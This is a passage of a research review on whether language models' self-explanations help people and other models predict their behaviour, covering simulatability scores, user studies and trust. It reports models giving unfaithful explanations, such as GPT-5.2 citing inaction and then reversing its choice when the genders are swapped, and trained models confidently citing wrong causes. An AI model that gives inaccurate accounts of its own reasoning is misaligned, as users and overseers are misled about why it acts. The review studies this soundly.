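Using real records avoids absurd inputs, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, but it also preserves the correlations between features. A letter that attributes a decision to missed payments can therefore get a high NSG even when the model penalises a postcode correlated with them.

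### A dilemma with the genders swapped

The clearest failure in the study was in the self-driving car dilemma, where GPT-5.2 broke the principle it had cited. The car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and its explanation was that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures".

Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that staying on course would kill the women and swerving would kill the men. The principle of inaction still implied staying on course, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A preference for saving women would explain both choices, while inaction explains only the first, but two answers are too few to establish what the model relied on. Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar switch on the same question.

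The first explanation is plausible and doesn't contradict itself, so only the second dilemma could expose the problem. Randomness might also have contributed, because each model answered each question only once. To test this, Mayne and colleagues questioned two other models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always predicts a model's most common answer. The ideal predictor's NSG was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while explanations achieved 36 and 35 per cent respectively. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

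Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure was −30 per cent, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily. Researchers can't use the test to assess this claim unless they ask the question many times and see whether the choices vary.

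In the income prediction task, changes to education and occupation were associated with more misleading explanations, but changes to sensitive characteristics (race, sex and age) were not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, however, leave race and marital status out of an explanation of a prediction that changed when those details changed.

### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. They recruited 28 volunteers and chose 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven altered versions. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it.

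Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 100 predictions for each type of alteration, this is a net gain of about 15 correct answers in 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the question a second time, but people who relied on their confidence would have greatly overestimated how much they had learned.

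The gain depended on how the researchers had altered the question.

| Alteration | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a key term | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" | 76% | 80% |
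| Reverse an assumption | "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about whether a president would visit, supposing that France had one and no king | 36% | 40% |
| Change a quantity word | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Let a language model write a new version (average of three models) | | 53% | 53% |

Participants also wrote down the reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped them predict GPT-4's answers when they included a criterion that applied to the new question. One participant read that programmes provide free school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would not say every student was guaranteed one. But some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's answer. One reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous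 jobs, GPT-4 would say police officers were in danger.

The same kind of explanation improved language models' accuracy far more than people's. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that the model and people both answered, their predictions matched only 60 per cent of the time, compared with around 50 per cent expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their annotators had the narrower task of judging what an explanation entails. Human readers may therefore gain much less than the model predictors that Mayne and colleagues tested.

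Model predictors can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a classifier would sort texts, for example by the profession of the person described. Half of the test items were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. Given only a task description and the category names, predictors scored over 70 per cent on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least two fifths of the classifier's errors, possibly by making the same mistakes themselves.

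Adding explanations changed few predictions. One explanation of the category "dentist" listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor", and both got the same average score. NSG subtracts the accuracy that a predictor reaches without explanations, so prior knowledge doesn't inflate the score. But if the predictor mostly solves the task on its own, a good explanation and a useless one can get equally low scores.

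The form of the explanation matters too. In a follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages to measure how often GPT-5-mini predicted a model's exact answer.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| A fixed template that quotes the most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
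| An explanation that the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| A fluent sentence that another model wrote from the attribution results | About 2 |
| A fixed template that names the most influential word | About 0 |

A stilted template that quoted the evidence was much more useful than a fluent paraphrase. The large gain from chains of thought may be specific to this task, because both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and reasoning that repeated parts of the passage could help with the second question whichever model wrote it. When the predictor used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the average gain fell only from 24.0 to 18.2 points. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their tasks, where the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more predictive than the models' chains of thought.

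### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Most of these studies took their questions from existing datasets. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to prompts from real conversations. They collected 30 responses to each prompt. An AI investigator then picked out something unexpected in them and ran 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause.

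A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused it.

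Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Five models then judged the claims, with and without the original model's explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the judgements of any of the five.

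The researchers next trained both models on the results of thousands of investigations, so that the models would explain their behaviour by listing causes and supporting experiments. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and the strong predictors had already been doing well from the transcript alone.

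A separate test suggests that a model can learn to give a typical cause for its behaviour without learning when that cause applies. Qwen3-8B judged whether people in online anecdotes had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. When asked to explain verdicts that agreed with the user's, the trained model cited the user's opinion as the cause in 84 per cent of the cases where that opinion had swayed the verdict and 82 per cent of those where it hadn't.

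Training on a narrower task worked better. The same two models learned to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their behaviour, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the transcript. But a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign of the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, although the two studies tested for it differently.

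### Why the results differ

Qwen3-8B took part in both studies, which makes them easier to compare.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model explained | Ordinary decisions about short profiles and dilemmas | Unexpected behaviour on open-ended prompts |
| How the input changed | Usually one or two listed features | An edit that the investigator thought might matter |
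| What predictors had to judge | Which of two answers the model would give | Whether a behaviour would become much more or less common |
| Effect of Qwen3-8B's untrained explanations | NSG of 29% | No improvement |

The choice of model can't be the main reason the results differ, since the same model gave both. Mayne and colleagues let it reason before answering, and Karvonen and colleagues did not. But the Gemma 3 models in Mayne and colleagues' study, which don't reason in this way, still had an NSG of 18 to 37 per cent. The choice of predictors isn't a good explanation either. Stronger predictors gain less, but the untrained explanations didn't help even the weak predictors that Karvonen and colleagues used.

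The tasks and the counterfactuals could still explain the difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it lies in the task, and Mayne and colleagues' results offer some support for this. A patient's profile lists every feature that could matter, so an explanation that names the important ones directly answers the predictor's question. The gains were much smaller when Mayne and colleagues used tasks without such profiles. NSG was 6 per cent on the driving dilemmas, and 3 and 9 per cent for the two models they tested on questions about social stereotypes.

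The counterfactuals probably contribute too. NSG fell when Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to change. In the study of unexpected behaviour, the investigator had considered even the false claims promising, so a predictor couldn't easily dismiss them. An explanation has to be very specific to show that renaming two parameters matters while deleting the surrounding code does not.

Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour that had surprised an observer. A model that writes plausible explanations is likely to do worst on such cases, because the plausible cause is often not the real one. When Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, its reasoning text cited the show's popularity. The model chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 when it was last.

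Both results may therefore be right. Explanations can help people anticipate ordinary decisions in a familiar format but not surprising ones, which are often why someone asked for an explanation. To separate the effect of format from the effect of surprise, researchers would need to test the same model's explanations of surprising decisions about profiles and of ordinary responses to open-ended prompts.

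### Objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't judge self-explanations by changing a model's input and comparing its outputs. They set simulation aside in a footnote, describing it as a concept based on faithfulness and plausibility, but some of their objections apply to simulation too.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an explanation can fail a simulation test merely because the model happened to answer differently the second time. Repeated sampling is the usual remedy. Mayne and colleagues used it to estimate the size of the problem for two models, and Karvonen and colleagues used it in all their experiments.

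Even a trivial change in wording, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. If a counterfactual differs from the original in punctuation as well as in meaning, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Mayne and colleagues limit this problem by using the same template for every profile. They also found that NSG stayed between 26 and 30 per cent when they addressed Qwen3-32B as a diagnostic assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and made similar changes of role in two other tasks. This tested changes to the instructions in only one model, and doesn't show that its answers would stay the same if a comma were removed. Some of the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Hong and Roth let a language model rewrite the text freely, which offers less protection against unintended changes in wording.

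Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that synthetic inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit. This concern applies to questions that language models wrote, and much less to real patient records.

Another objection, that a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input, is less of a problem for simulation tests. Such a model may still call a review positive after researchers have deleted every positive word. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that this can be evidence against an explanation that attributes the answer to those words. A simulation test would also count it against the explanation, because a reader who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the model's answer to change.

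Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments instead. A medical model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, and several models could argue for different conclusions. The doctor can check each point against the patient's test results without knowing why the model raised it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong here, since a sound argument about the patient is useful however it was produced. Their claim is more convincing when the model makes the decision. A loan officer who wants to know how a model will treat the next applicant has to find out whether the model acts on the argument it gives.

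## How user studies measure coherence and understanding

The most direct way to find out whether people consider an explanation coherent is to ask them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* to check the materials for an experiment on AI models. They had generated explanations for answers to questions about images, such as which country on a chart had the second lowest GDP per person. Most of the explanations argued for the answer they accompanied. The rest were controls, either mismatched explanations taken from a different question of the same type or vacuous ones made up of stock phrases that would suit any image.

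Four annotators rated 60 items without knowing whether each text argued for the candidate answer or was a control. For coherence, they rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation "reads as reasoning for the candidate answer", regardless of whether the answer was correct. The texts that argued for the answer averaged 4.54 and the controls 1.92. In the main experiment, plausible explanations lowered the rate at which 14 AI models rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average.

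The wording of the question determined which kind of coherence the annotators rated. One mismatched text describes a line for Tajikistan that rises from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent and concludes that the change is about 0.5. Its sentences agree with each other, so it is internally coherent. But mismatched texts averaged only 1.88, because they had nothing to do with the answer. If annotators had been asked whether the sentences contradicted each other, they might have scored the same texts close to 5.

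Annotators agreed less on coherence (0.50) than on readability (0.70), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With only 11 or 12 items of each kind, small differences in the ratings mean little, but the gap in coherence between 4.54 and 1.92 is too large to dismiss. The controls were also harder to read, averaging 3.66 for readability against 4.75, so the two sets of texts differed in more than coherence. Because the annotators ignored correctness, a well-argued defence of a wrong answer could get the top coherence score.

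Answers to broader questions are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable to people. If a study asks for a single rating of plausibility in this sense, researchers can't tell from a low rating whether the explanation seemed incoherent, hard to understand, or both.

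### Satisfaction and the feeling of understanding

Many studies use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used all eight statements, which cover whether the explanations help people understand the model, are satisfying, have enough detail, seem complete, show how to use the model, serve the user's goals, show how accurate the model is, and help people judge when to trust it. None covers whether the parts of an explanation fit together or whether the system behaves as described.

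To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details that many people found confusing to read. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means that answers to different statements tended to be correlated. They would also be correlated if every statement measured the same general liking for the explanation.

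Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and included both irrelevant details and false statements, so the test can't show which of these flaws the scale detects. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but the evidence seems too weak to support that conclusion.

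Researchers sometimes use the statements to measure something else. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used seven of them and described them as assessing perceived coherence, among other qualities, although none of the seven is about coherence.

Small changes in wording also matter. The first statement in the 2018 draft was "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." In the 2025 version, people rate whether they know from the explanation how the software works. Elena could understand every word of her letter and still not know how the bank's model works. According to the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), studies presented as measuring understanding differ in the same way, with participants answering questions about the system in some and about the explanation itself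 in others.

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which people in made-up scenarios should claim their state pension. During ten practice scenarios, one group got useful explanations of the best choice, another got "placebic" explanations that added nothing new, and a third got none. Participants rated the useful and placebic explanations as equally satisfying. But in ten further scenarios without help, the group that had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group. Compared with the group that got no explanations, they earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy, but their errors weren't significantly smaller.

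In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a more careful scale for one part of understanding, the feeling of being able to predict a system. They reduced 60 candidate statements to six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and tested these with 200 people. In a second study with 200 people, adding explanations changed how predictable a text classifier felt but not how often people predicted it correctly. Making the classifier more random worsened people's predictions but didn't make it feel less predictable. The scale still has some value, since people with higher scores predicted the classifier better.

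These results fit the earlier findings of *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improved people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on tests of it. Studies that measure only opinions should therefore be read with caution. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, 128 participants reported more understanding and more trust when they had explanations, and those whose sense of understanding rose most also gained the most trust. The paper points out that this doesn't show that one caused the other, since the study measured perceived understanding but didn't manipulate it separately.

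### Predicting the system's output

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to test how accurate an explanation must be for people to learn from it. They invented both the data and the AI, so they knew the true explanation of every decision, and participants had no relevant prior knowledge.

Each of the 200 participants saw a series of wiggly lines. Every line was random except for one stretch, 15 per cent of its length, where the researchers had added a peak or a valley. The simulated AI put lines with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. Because the random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the explanation, a heatmap over the line, to know where to look. A fully correct heatmap covered the right stretch. For other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so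 that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the right stretch, but it looked just as convincing.

Participants predicted the class of 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more with heatmaps but no feedback. Guessing would get half of these right. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of heatmap | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
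|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 | 13 |

Participants were significantly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. The estimated loss in accuracy was 6.6 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so heatmaps that are 85 per cent correct might do no harm or might lead people to make almost three extra mistakes in 20. Baer and colleagues had planned to call a loss negligible only if they could rule out a loss of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, and they couldn't. The study therefore doesn't show that people can tolerate explanations that are 15 per cent wrong.

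Accuracy was only 1.9 points lower at 55 per cent correctness than at 70 per cent, and here the researchers could rule out a 10-point loss. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere above 70 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. But people in the 70 per cent group were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The averages also don't show that some participants learned to predict the AI and others didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

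Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap. It showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that what mattered was the difference between a peak and a valley. Six people in that group described only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or simply didn't help.

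### Asking people to state the rule

An open question can reveal things that a prediction score misses. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 lines correctly after seeing fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the 11 who didn't name the right pattern may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. Two other people named the right pattern but predicted fewer than 16 lines correctly. Short answers are also hard to code, and two coders initially agreed on 86.5 per cent of them.

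Across all four groups, 126 people named a wrong pattern and only 37 named none. Even with the worst heatmaps, most participants formed some idea of how the AI worked, for example that it looked for an overall trend. Baer and colleagues note that an incorrect explanation can lead someone to a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. A prediction score near 50 per cent can't distinguish that person from someone who knows they are guessing.

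Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, these ratings correlated with participants' accuracy at .28 to .43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. Of the people with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. 40 per cent still agreed when the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct, and 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent correct.

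The low correlations at 70 and 55 per cent are partly inevitable. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about .11. The actual figures were .131 and .125, so most of the variation was probably luck, which no rating could track. Scores in the 85 per cent group varied much more (.179), so luck doesn't explain why most correlations there were also near zero. Ratings were also of little use among the 28 people who had correct heatmaps but scored below 80 per cent, with correlations between −.15 and .10. The groups were small and the analyses exploratory, but the results suggest that self-ratings are least informative about people who haven't understood.

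Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method to examine people's mental models, because different methods may give different results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system weren't better at predicting its behavior. They also suggest a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for mistakes that researchers have planted in an explanation. This would directly test whether people notice incoherence.

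They also suggest breaking a person's explanation into separate claims and counting how many match an expert's. Their expert account of cruise control contains six claims, so someone who gives three of them scores 50 per cent. This measures completeness, but the score would not change if the person added two claims that contradicted each other.

### Finding the intruder

Some explanations consist of a concept that researchers think they have discovered inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components, called latents, each of which is active on only a few inputs. If a latent represents a concept, the texts that activate it should have something in common. Suppose four of these sentences activate a particular latent and one doesn't:

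1. The flight left two hours late.
2. The court postponed the trial until May.
3. The soup needs more salt.
4. Her visa is still pending after six months.
5. The builders are a week behind schedule.

Someone who picks the odd one out of five examples has recognised that the other four belong together, even if she can't put the concept into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used this task on 56 latents from a small language model, adapting a 2009 test in which people looked for the odd word out in a list. People were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and 78 per cent of the time when the examples activated the latent most strongly. They scored over 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven. The raters were the researchers themselves, so outsiders might do worse. Claude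 Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same task had a correlation of 0.84 with the researchers' scores.

The task shows that people can see a common theme, but the theme might not be what activates the latent. All four sentences above are about delays, but they also all mention a length of time or a date. To separate the two, the intruder would have to be something like "The concert starts at eight on Friday," which mentions a time but not a delay. Paulo and Belrose drew their intruders from texts that activated other latents, which doesn't guarantee such a close contrast. They also highlighted the words that activated the latent, and highlighted random words in the intruder, so a rater might sometimes have spotted the intruder just because its highlighting made no sense. Even if people identify the concept correctly, the task doesn't test whether the latent affects the model's output.

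The share of latents that count as interpretable depends on the accuracy researchers require. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires 50 per cent. If it required only a result significantly better than chance, 61 of its 141 latents would pass. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) illustrates a similar test for images, in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images belongs with the first set.

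### How people use attributions

Prediction scores show how often people are right but not how they reached their answers. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they used five measurements to predict an AI model's decisions, for example about the quality of a wine. In some sessions the students saw attributions, and in others they saw importance scores, which leave out the direction of each measurement's influence.

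With attributions, all the students used the same strategy. They roughly added up the bars on each side and chose the side with more. With importance scores, they used three:

- They looked at the most important measurements and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values.
- They guessed the direction of each score from experience and then added the scores up.
- They looked for patterns in the scores alone. One student thought that a wine was type 1 if "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, whatever its actual levels of either.

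Some became confused and ignored the explanation.

The researchers then built a computer model of each strategy. In the basic form of the model, a simulated person remembers earlier cases and chooses the answer that the most similar ones support. Each remembered case has a weight of e^(−αd + A), where d is its distance from the new case, α is how sharply the person distinguishes between cases, and A is how fresh the memory is. A equals −0.5 ln(t), where t is the time since the person saw the case, so a case seen four times as long ago has half the weight. The simulated person forgets a case completely once A falls below a threshold.

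Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested these models on 335 people recruited online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. They identified the strategy that best matched each person's answers. When people had importance scores, 37 to 39 per cent of sessions matched the adding strategy, depending on the dataset, but 22 to 35 per cent matched a strategy that ignores the explanation. The answers of about 14 per cent of participants best matched random guessing.

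CoAX fitted people's answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models. However, a model with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any data better. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better), CoAX was only slightly ahead for people given importance scores or no explanation. For people given attributions, a small neural network beat it by 21.3 to 25.7. The study is therefore better evidence that people use a variety of strategies than that CoAX identified each person's strategy correctly.

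The adding strategy also shows that an explanation can reveal the answer in forward simulation, since people can add up the bars without learning anything about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues partly avoided this by also testing people after removing the explanations. Those who had trained with explanations still did better than those who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the model.

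Researchers can run simulated participants through a planned study to see which designs look promising. In one simulation, participants without explanations made worse predictions when given more measurements, while those with attributions made better ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues warn that real user studies are still necessary, and that CoAX doesn't cover satisfaction, trust or counterfactual simulation.

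### Designing a study to isolate coherence

Baer and colleagues varied how correct their heatmaps were and kept their appearance the same. A study of coherence has to vary how well an explanation fits together instead, while keeping the explanation's faithfulness, length and fluency and the system's accuracy fixed.

Internal coherence is hard to separate from faithfulness because at least one of two contradictory sentences must be false. A study that compares a true, coherent explanation with a self-contradictory one therefore varies both at once. One solution is to put the same number of false sentences in each explanation.

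Suppose researchers write a simulated bank model that refuses anyone whose debts exceed a third of their income and ignores everything else. Elena owes €12,000 and earns €30,000, so it refuses her. Each participant reads one of four versions of her letter. Versions in the same row differ only in their last sentence.

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four sentences true | The model compared your debts with your income. Your debts were above its limit. It would have approved you if you owed €9,000. It counted your recent move against you. | The model compared your debts with your income. Your debts were above its limit. It would have approved you if you owed €9,000. It took no account of your debts. |
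| One of four sentences true | The model checked your missed payments. You missed more than it allows. It took no account of your recent move. It counted your missed payments against you. | The model checked your missed payments. You missed more than it allows. It took no account of your recent move. It counted your missed payments in your favour. |

A fifth group sees only the model's decisions, and a sixth gets letters of the same length that contain no reasons, like the placebic explanations in the pension study. Before the experiment, separate raters who don't know the letters' purpose judge them for coherence and fluency. If the raters also find the incoherent letters less fluent, the researchers rewrite those letters.

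Every group judges the same 24 applications, of which the model gets 18 right and six wrong, based on whether the applicants later repaid. The files contain enough evidence, such as a recent pay rise, for a careful reader to spot the mistakes. If the model were always right, a participant who accepts every decision would look the same as one who checks. Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI that was always right, and they propose that future studies vary the AI's correctness separately from the explanation's. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes both right and wrong answers, as well as a group that sees no explanations. It also asks participants whether they know how to solve each problem before they see the AI's answer, which helps separate those who could check the answer from those who couldn't.

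The bank study would have four main outcome measures:

- Opinion: how well participants feel they understand the model, and how satisfying they find the letters.
- Reliance: how often they accept the model's right decisions and how often they accept its wrong ones.
- Prediction: how often they correctly predict its decisions on new applicants, without letters.
- Rule: what they write when asked how the model decides.

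If coherent letters improved opinions and led people to accept more wrong decisions, but didn't improve people's predictions, then coherence would have made people more confident without teaching them anything. If coherence improved predictions only when the letters were mostly true, it would seem to help people absorb what a letter contains, so its value would depend on how faithful the letter is.

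The design still has a flaw, because the two letters in each row contain the same number of falsehoods but not the same falsehoods. In the top row, the coherent letter might lead people to think that moving house matters, while the incoherent one might make them doubt that debts matter. The researchers should therefore include some new applicants who differ only in their debts and others who differ only in whether they have moved, and score the two sets separately.

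The study would also need many participants. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would be enough to detect an 8.6-point difference in accuracy between two groups. Testing whether coherence matters more in mostly true letters than in mostly false ones means comparing two differences, which doubles the variance of the estimate. Researchers would then need about 100 people per group, or 600 in total, to detect a gap of the same size. Even this could be too few, because scores may vary more than expected. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of .173, but it was .237 in the group with fully correct heatmaps.

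## What coherence does to trust and reliance

Suppose a loan officer reads that the model refused Elena a loan because of two missed payments, and has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. The explanation can influence the officer in two ways. The officer can check its content, for instance by counting the missed payments in Elena's file, or can skip the check and take the explanation's fluency, or the mere fact that the model gave reasons, as a sign of competence.

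We can tell the routes apart by looking at right and wrong answers separately. If people check explanations, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they treat explanations as a sign of competence, they should accept more of both.

Checking takes effort, and people often skip it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, which the data showed to be wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate language models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed errors pass. They also often confused correctness with relevance and consistency.

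The second route doesn't depend on AI. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with a reason, and that an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, point out that when complying had more serious consequences, people paid attention and an informative reason worked better than an empty one. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans may therefore read more carefully than a volunteer in an online study.

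### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

Contradictions made participants examine the answers more closely. One participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first said the car came out in 2008 and later said 2006, so the participant questioned it for three more rounds and got the right answer.

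The explanations in this study gave details supporting an answer, so they were justifications. But nine of the 16 participants, at least under some conditions, took them as descriptions of how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

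| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

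Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as we would expect if people took explanations as a sign of competence. Without sources, agreement rose by 11.0 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones. With sources, it rose by 6.5 and 8.7. Participants couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

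Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 per cent when it included an explanation. The explanations seem to have discouraged questions that might have exposed the error.

Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Participants agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only when they had sources. But 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened a source, 24.2 per cent if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5 per cent if they had no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The links in the experiment were also real, relevant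 and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes invent sources. A fake link that nobody opens could make a wrong answer look better supported.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right. Adding one gained 6.5 points when the system was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the system's accuracy, the gain would outweigh the loss once the system was right more than 57 per cent of the time. Theta was right only half the time, which made the harm of explanations easier to see. With a much more accurate system, explanations could help people get more answers right overall while making them worse at catching the remaining errors.

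Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't.

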